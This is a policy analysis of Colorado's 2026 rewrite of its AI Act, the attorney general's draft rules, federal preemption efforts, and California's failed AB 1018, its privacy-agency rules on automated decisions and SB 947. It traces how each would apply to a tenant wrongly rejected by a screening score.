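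Neither bill passed in its original form. Days before the session closed, Rodriguez proposed postponing the act from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and the legislature did so through SB 25B-004. Polis then convened a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). Rodriguez put most of the group's proposals into SB 26-189. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* shows that he introduced it on May 1, 2026, and that Polis signed it on May 14. Weiser had complained that the 2024 act moved through the legislature too quickly, but its replacement took two weeks, though after months of negotiation.

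The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It compares with the old one, and with what EPIC and its allies wanted in 2024, as follows:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act | EPIC and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies | Complete ban |
| Testing | Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Neither | Stronger assessments |
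| Explanation | Principal reason, system's contribution, data used | System's role, with more detail on request | Reasons a person can act on |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Keep the right to appeal |
| Special defenses | Presumption of care; defense for fixing violations | Neither, but a 60-day right to cure until 2030 | Remove "overbroad" defenses |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Also private suits and district attorneys |

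The new law is broader in a few respects. It covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in a decision, with exceptions for tools such as calculators and databases. It would probably cover a screening service that only matches names against court records, which the District's bill might have missed. It also has no exemption for small deployers. The legislature removed the old presumption and defense, as the coalition wanted, but only because it also removed the duty of care to which they applied.

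The threshold for coverage is higher, however. An output must now "materially influence" a decision, meaning it must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome. Decisions about legal services are no longer covered. Most health-care providers are exempt except as employers, and insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms automatically count as complying in their insurance business.

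Enforcement also looks weak. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming it will need 0.4 of an additional employee. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but with so little added staff the department will not find many violations among the state's employers, landlords and lenders. This limited capacity is a strong argument for the private suits that EPIC wanted.

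### One rejected applicant under both laws

A woman applies for an apartment in Denver. The landlord, a company with 200 employees, buys a score from a screening company and rejects her because the score is too low. The score counts an eviction filing against someone else with the same name. Applicants of her race also get passing scores half as often as other applicants.

Under the 2024 act, the landlord would have told her about the system and its purpose before using it. The rejection would have included the principal reason and the type and source of the data, so she could have spotted the eviction record, corrected it and appealed. The landlord's yearly impact assessment should have revealed the racial gap. The landlord would then have had to take reasonable steps to address it and tell the attorney general if it amounted to discrimination. If the landlord had done nothing, the attorney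 general could have sued under this act, but the applicant could not.

Under the 2026 act, a prominent link on the application page is enough notice. If the landlord rejects the applicant, he has 30 days to describe the decision and the score's role in it, and to explain her rights. She can then ask for the name of the system and its developer, and for the types and sources of data, as far as the developer has supplied them. If she learns that the score used eviction records, she can request her data and have the false filing corrected.

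The right to correction does not extend to scores, so the landlord can correct the filing and leave the score as it is. The applicant therefore also needs a human to reconsider the decision. The act requires the reviewer to have training, power to overrule the decision and access to the relevant evidence, and not to simply defer to the score. But the landlord has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A landlord with one vacancy and 50 applicants might say that holding the apartment open for a review is not reasonable.

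The act also sets no deadline for answering her request. The attorney general's proposed rules would give companies ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 to answer it, according to AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a comment letter from a trade association of lenders. If the landlord used all the time it had, she could wait 75 days for an answer even if she wrote back on the day the explanation arrived, and by then somebody else would probably be living in the apartment.

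The racial gap may go unnoticed, because nobody has to measure it. She can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new act helps somewhat by confirming that both the landlord and the screening company can be liable and by voiding contracts that shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other. That gives both of them a financial reason to test the score. But before suing, she would have to suspect a pattern, and the disclosures cover only her own case.

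### What EPIC wants from the rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and allows other rules that "implement and clarify" it. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, submitted on July 13, 2026, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the attorney general to use that power to recover some of the protections lost in the repeal. They recommended California's privacy rules, among other texts, as a guide. A rule can clarify a vague term but cannot restore a duty that the legislature repealed, so some of their requests are much more likely to succeed than others.

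EPIC's easiest request to grant concerns the right to cure, which gives a company 60 days to fix a violation. The attorney general must offer that period only if he considers a cure possible, and need not offer it for knowing or repeated violations. EPIC wants him to say that a cure will rarely be possible, because a lost job or apartment has usually gone to someone else. The statute leaves him free to take that view. EPIC also asked for a rule ending the right to cure, apparently overlooking that the act already ends it on January 1, 2030. The attorney general probably could not end it sooner by rule.

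He could also grant much of what EPIC wants on disclosures. The legislature expressly told him to clarify what people must learn after an adverse outcome, so he could require a landlord to write "eviction filings from Denver County Court" instead of "public records". EPIC also wants the notice given before a decision to describe the training data, the weight of each factor and the company's testing. That is harder to justify, since the act requires this notice only to say that the company uses the technology and how to learn more.

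EPIC wants the act to apply when someone uses a general chatbot such as ChatGPT to produce a score or prediction for a decision. This fits the text well, because the exemption for tools that summarize information does not cover a score that materially influences the outcome. A separate exclusion, for chatbots that nobody intends for consequential decisions and whose terms of use forbid that use, is more troublesome. A landlord who asks a chatbot to rank 50 applicants clearly intends that use, but a rule should make that explicit.

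EPIC wants "consequential decision" interpreted as broadly as in its scorecard, where the term includes effects on a person's reputation. The attorney general cannot go that far, because the act lists seven areas of life and reputation is not one of them. He could adopt several of EPIC's narrower examples, such as choosing which apartment in a building a tenant gets or ranking employees for layoffs. Others, such as scoring drivers for car insurance and limiting a patient's medical care, largely fall under the exemptions for insurers and health care.

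EPIC also wants the affected person's view, not the company's, to determine whether an outcome is "adverse". A rule could stop a company from escaping the law by calling a worse offer a success. But the act defines an adverse outcome by what happened, such as a refusal or materially worse terms, and a test based only on how people felt would replace that definition. EPIC suggests that a person loses some autonomy even when an algorithm's result is as good as a human's would have been. That may be true, but a loss of autonomy alone is not an adverse outcome under the act.

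EPIC's request for risk assessments before use is the least likely to succeed, because the legislature had just removed the requirement for impact assessments. EPIC's better argument is that the Colorado Privacy Act already requires assessments for some processing of personal data. The attorney general could remind companies of that duty but could not extend it to businesses that the privacy law does not cover.

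The Future of Privacy Forum, or FPF (2026), filed comments the same day but used the privacy law for a different purpose. It asked the department to align the two laws' definitions, notices and consumer rights so that a company could comply with both at once. This is a sensible aim, provided the rules do not adopt the weaker requirement each time.

### The draft rules

The attorney general published proposed rules on August 11. *科羅拉多州將辦AI監管聽證會 聚焦就業工具與隱私保護* (林, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes the two tests they offered for when a system "materially influences" a decision. Under the lower test, an output counts unless its effect is negligible, trivial or incidental. If the manager looked at the applicant's score and the decision matched it, the rules would presume that the score had influenced the decision. The landlord could rebut this by showing, for example, that the manager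 had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the score.

Under the higher test, an output may fall outside the law if other factors played a significantly greater role. The Denver landlord could argue that income mattered far more than the score, and the applicant would lose all her rights under the act. EPIC had asked the department to make clear that a human "rubber stamp" does not take a decision outside the law, and the lower test would do much more to ensure that.

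An interim draft followed on October 6. It kept a presumption of influence, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that companies should have at least 12 months after the final rules to comply. The department had kept the January 1 date and said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw's complaint that this promise is not binding is fair, but the legislature set the date in the act, and a rule probably cannot move it.

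At the public hearing on October 26, technology and banking groups also asked for more time, and Williams testified for EPIC. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step, but Williams warned that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. There was no sign of final rules by early December 2026. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the compliance date.

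### Federal pressure

Colorado revised its law while the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Polis supported the moratorium, but Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed it. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination and directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

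An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the dispute moved to court. In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the 2024 act, claiming that it violated the First Amendment and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 while the case continued. According to Arnold & Porter, the court did so because the legislature was likely to replace the act, not because the court had accepted xAI's arguments.

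EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that SB 26-189 removed many of the disputed provisions, which may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit was still pending on October 8. By early December, there was no sign of a ruling against the new act. A new First Amendment challenge would probably have to target the disclosure rules, and courts usually give states more room to require factual disclosures from businesses.

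In a proposed policy statement of July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that SB 26-189 "poses many of the same concerns" as the old act, and that the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices might preempt it. The FTC argues that the liability provisions pressure developers to alter accurate outputs, which could deceive customers. But those provisions apply discrimination law that already existed, so if the argument were correct, it would also apply to ordinary civil rights law whenever a company uses software. The argument also gives little reason to object to the notices, corrections and human reviews that make up most of the new law, since none of them requires a developer to change a model's output.

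EPIC opposes preemption and wants states to keep the power to protect their residents from harmful technology. States have that power for now, since Congress does not appear to have preempted state AI laws and an FTC policy statement cannot do so without support from the courts.

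## California's bills and privacy agency rules

California has tried to regulate automated decisions by statute and agency rule, and EPIC has worked on both. The main bill, AB 1018, would have covered businesses and public bodies, but it died in the Senate in August 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's general privacy law, finished its rules, but they are much narrower than its first draft.

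### What AB 1018 would have required

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018, the Automated Decisions Safety Act, in February 2025. It was her third attempt at such a law and the first to require outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The bill's sponsors were TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union.

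The bill applied to software that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "assist or replace" human judgment in a consequential decision. As of April 2025, such decisions included those about jobs, housing, health care, utilities, elections and criminal sentencing. State and local agencies counted as deployers too.

A developer would have had to evaluate its system before release and every year afterward. For each approved use, it would have had to record how accurate the system should be, whether the system would deliberately treat protected groups differently, and whether it was likely to affect them unequally. If either was true, the developer would also have had to say whether the difference was necessary and whether it had considered alternatives. An independent auditor would have checked the work. The attorney general could have demanded the full evaluation, but the public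 would have seen only a summary of the auditor's feedback.

If a tenant score passed 60 applicants in one racial group and 30 in another, AB 1018 would have required the developer to write down the gap and say whether it was necessary, but would not have stopped anyone from selling or using the score. The bill contained neither the District's ban on discriminatory effects nor Colorado's duty of care. It left the score's legality to California's existing civil rights laws, and a court could have treated compliance with AB 1018 as relevant to a discrimination claim but not conclusive.

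The bill required deployers to tell people about the system before making a decision and let them opt out. Deployers had to send a second notice within five days after the decision, and people then had 30 days to correct their data or appeal. A deployer whose system affected about 6,000 people in three years also needed an independent audit by 2030. Individuals could not sue under the bill, but the attorney general, local prosecutors, the state's Civil Rights Department and, in employment cases, the Labor Commissioner could sue for up to $25,000 per violation.

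### EPIC's letter and the Assembly vote

On April 15, 2025, EPIC (2025) joined dozens of labor, consumer and civil rights groups in a letter supporting the bill. The groups argued that companies should test these tools before using them on the public. They also argued that people should know when a tool will help decide something important, get an explanation afterward, and be able to opt out, correct errors and appeal. They added that state protections mattered more because the federal government was retreating from AI safeguards.

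As evidence of bias, the letter said that banks' lending models had been twice as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. This slightly overstates the investigation it cites. The news outlet The Markup found that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black mortgage applicants than similar white ones, using public data that did not include credit scores. The letter's other example, a health-care algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were, is supported by stronger research.

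The coalition requested no amendments in its letter, although the bill included neither the ban nor the right to private lawsuits that EPIC and its allies had demanded in Colorado four months earlier. EPIC did not mention these gaps in its own statement either, where it did not need other signers' agreement. The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 on June 2. EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) described the bill as similar to the Colorado AI Act.

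### The dispute over scope and cost

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a large coalition of trade groups against the bill. The coalition mainly objected that the bill treated tools that only help a person decide the same as tools that replace the person. It also argued that discrimination through software was already illegal, and that human decisions can be more biased and harder to inspect than software decisions. It said companies would go back to relying on people if compliance became too expensive.

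CalChamber's point about human bias is a good one, but it also supports testing software if software is easier to inspect than a manager's judgment. Limiting the law to software that replaces people would leave out many of the cases EPIC cares about, such as when a recruiter reads only the top of a list ranked by software.

The coalition wanted companies to assess themselves, arguing that there were few qualified auditors and that they could charge inflated fees if the law required audits. The Assembly privacy committee's staff replied that federal guidance from 2022 had called for independent evaluation, and that the bill exempted deployers whose systems affected fewer than 6,000 people. Bauer-Kahan chaired that committee, so its analysis of her bill was not neutral. Still, the staff conceded that the timing of audits needed more discussion and that the bill might need to define a single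 violation more clearly.

If a company failed to send notices to 1,000 applicants and a court counted each missing notice as a separate violation, the penalty could reach $25 million. The Senate later added factors for courts to weigh, including the seriousness of the misconduct and the company's assets, which would have made such a penalty less likely for an honest mistake.

Public bodies objected to the cost as well. CalMatters' *AB 1018*, a collection of the bill's texts and official analyses, includes these estimates:

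- The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year afterward.
- The State Water Board expected costs in the millions each year, and thought the definition might cover Excel workbooks.
- The courts' costs were "likely in the hundreds of millions annually", partly because they might lose the tools that judges use to assess defendants before trial. The universities, non-profits and other bodies that develop those tools had little financial reason to comply.

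In its Judicial Council of California's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the courts' policymaking body opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

These figures come from the bodies that would have had to comply, and they depend heavily on how each body interpreted the definition. The prison department reported using no automated decision systems, but then listed several tools that score people's risk of reoffending. Later amendments helped by explicitly excluding spreadsheets and removing criminal justice from the list of decisions.

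The estimates also show what serious enforcement might cost. California's Justice Department expected to need up to $2.5 million, and the Civil Rights Department wanted eight new positions. Colorado budgeted far less for its 2026 law.

### Amendments and defeat

The Senate amended the bill again on September 5, 2025, after earlier amendments had removed the right to opt out and the audits of deployers. The new text excluded generative AI systems that were not intended or advertised for consequential decisions, so the law might not have covered a landlord who asked a general chatbot to rank tenants. The amendments also shortened the record-keeping period.

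A week later, in the last hours of the session, Bauer-Kahan held the bill over to 2026. The Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) said the pause would allow more talks with interested groups and Governor Gavin Newsom's office. By then the bill had more than 70 opponents, according to CalMatters (2025). Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the tech industry's concerns helped stop it.

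The bill returned on August 21, 2026, without its impact assessments or audits. The Orange County Business Council, in OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), called the changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill, arguing that the risk of lawsuits would discourage small and midsize firms from adopting AI. CalChamber (2026) told senators that Colorado's experience was a warning, and complained that the bill lacked a 60-day right to cure and enforcement by the attorney general alone. Amendments on August 28 supplied both. This is how the bill shrank:

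| | April 2025 | September 2025 | August 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by developers | Before release and yearly | Before release and yearly | None |
| Independent audits | Developers and larger deployers | Developers, from 2030 | None |
| Right to opt out | Yes | No | No |
| Explanation | Within 5 days of any decision | Within 5 days of any decision | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, with details on request |
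| Correction and appeal | After any decision | After any decision | After an adverse outcome, if the deployer has more than 25 employees |
| Who could sue | Attorney general, local prosecutors and two state agencies | The same | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to cure |

The final text could still have helped a woman whom a landlord rejected because her score included somebody else's eviction. She could have had the record corrected, and the landlord would then have had to determine whether the correction changed the outcome and, if so, reverse the decision where feasible. The right to correction in Colorado's 2026 law does not go that far.

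But she might not have learned of these rights in time. The landlord had 30 days to send her a short description of the decision. He had to mention the right to appeal only if she asked for more information, and he then had 30 business days to answer. The bill gave her 30 business days to seek a correction or appeal, but did not specify when that period began. If it began on the day of the decision, it could have ended a month before she received the details. The bill also did not require a human to decide the appeal.

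Job applicants fared worse because the final text required no explanation when software sorted résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications". An employer could have used that exception for the early screening that removes most applicants, where an explanation would be most useful.

The Senate ordered the bill to a third reading, the stage before a final vote, on August 30. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* lists no later floor vote, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* confirms that the bill missed the end-of-session deadline and is dead. It never reached Newsom. The amendments had removed nearly everything that would reveal a pattern of discrimination, but CalChamber still objected and wanted to drop the remaining notices and appeals too.

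### The privacy agency's rules

California's privacy law already required the agency to write rules on people's rights to opt out of automated decision-making technology and to learn about its use, so the agency did not need a new bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) notes that companies must provide "meaningful information about the logic" of a decision and describe its likely outcome. AB 1018 would have left those rules in place and added its own duties.

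The agency began its formal rulemaking in November 2024 with a broad draft. The draft covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, for example by producing a score that a person used as a key factor in a decision. It also covered some profiling of workers, students and people in public places, and profiling for targeted advertising. EPIC filed comments on February 19, 2025. Business groups pressed for a narrower text, and in April a coalition wrote to the agency urging it not to weaken the draft.

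The agency narrowed the rules anyway. Its board adopted the final version in July 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that the company uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. They cover only decisions to provide or deny housing, lending or other financial services, education, work or pay, or health care. The agency dropped insurance and criminal justice from that list, and it also dropped separate rules on opting out of profiling for advertising.

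The rules define human involvement fairly strictly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A property manager who simply follows the tenant score does not meet this definition, so the rules apply. But if the manager studies the score and the rest of the application, the rejected tenant has no right under these rules to a notice, an opt-out or an explanation, even if the score was the main reason for the rejection. This scope is close to what CalChamber wanted for AB 1018 and the opposite of what EPIC asks for in its scorecard.

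Where the rules apply, the company must give notice before using the technology. The notice must explain the purpose, how the system works, what kinds of personal information affect the output, and what happens to people who opt out. Afterward, people can ask how the system reached its result and how the company used that result.

The right to opt out has large exceptions. A company can refuse an opt-out request if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, so many companies will be able to choose which of the two to offer. An employer or a college can also refuse if it uses the technology only to assess applicants and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An appeal may help someone with a false eviction record more than an opt-out would, but it comes only after the rejection.

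The rules also require a company to do a risk assessment before it starts certain activities, including selling personal data, handling sensitive data and using this technology for significant decisions. The company must weigh the benefits of the activity against the risks to privacy. The early draft would have prohibited the activity if the risks outweighed the benefits. The final text makes that prohibition only a goal of the assessment, which leaves the company much more room to proceed.

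The draft rules would have required companies to send the agency shortened versions of their assessments. Under the final rules, companies send basic information and a signed statement that they completed the assessments. They must provide the full assessments only if the agency or the attorney general asks for them. EPIC's worry about assessments that no outsider reads applies directly to the final rules. The agency could reduce the problem by requesting assessments regularly, perhaps starting with employers and tenant-screening companies.

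Companies must follow the rules on automated decisions from January 1, 2027, the same day Colorado's new law takes effect. They have until December 31, 2027 to finish risk assessments for activities that began before 2026, and the first filings are due on April 1, 2028. The agency and the attorney general enforce these duties, and individuals cannot sue over them. Government agencies and most non-profits are exempt because the privacy law mainly covers for-profit businesses above a certain size. AB 1018 would have covered public agencies and software that only assists a human.

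The rules EPIC recommended to Colorado's attorney general are a good model for what a notice should contain, but not for which systems to cover, because Colorado's law can apply even when a human takes a real part in the decision.

### Bills that reached the governor

EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* reviews the bills that Newsom signed in 2025 and six that he vetoed. The new laws included AB 325, which extended California's antitrust law to algorithmic pricing, and AB 566, which requires web browsers to let users signal to every site not to sell or share their data. EPIC called AB 566 a "landmark bill". It will make one existing privacy right much easier to use from 2027, but it does not govern decisions about jobs or housing.

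The legislature had more success with SB 7, a narrower bill on automated decisions by Senator Jerry McNerney, which would have barred employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire workers. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, saying he shared McNerney's concerns but found the rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

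McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947, sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions. The Senate gave it final approval on August 31 by 28 votes to 10 (California State Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2026), and Newsom signed it on September 30. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that union leaders had said his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for any presidential campaign. He signed seven of them. That pressure probably helped, though SB 947 also gave businesses much less to oppose than AB 1018 did.

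The new law bans firing or disciplining a worker solely on the basis of an automated system's output. If the employer relies mainly on the output, a human must corroborate it. The employer must then tell the worker about the system and, on request, describe the data behind the decision. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, write that no other state has such a ban on sole reliance. They also point to an unusual provision that forbids employers from using software to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against those workers.

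These limits cover discipline and termination but not hiring. They therefore require a human check before a warehouse worker is fired because software flagged slow work, but not before software rejects an applicant for the same job. The applicant can still sue for discrimination, but has a right to an explanation under the privacy agency's rules only if no human was meaningfully involved in the rejection.
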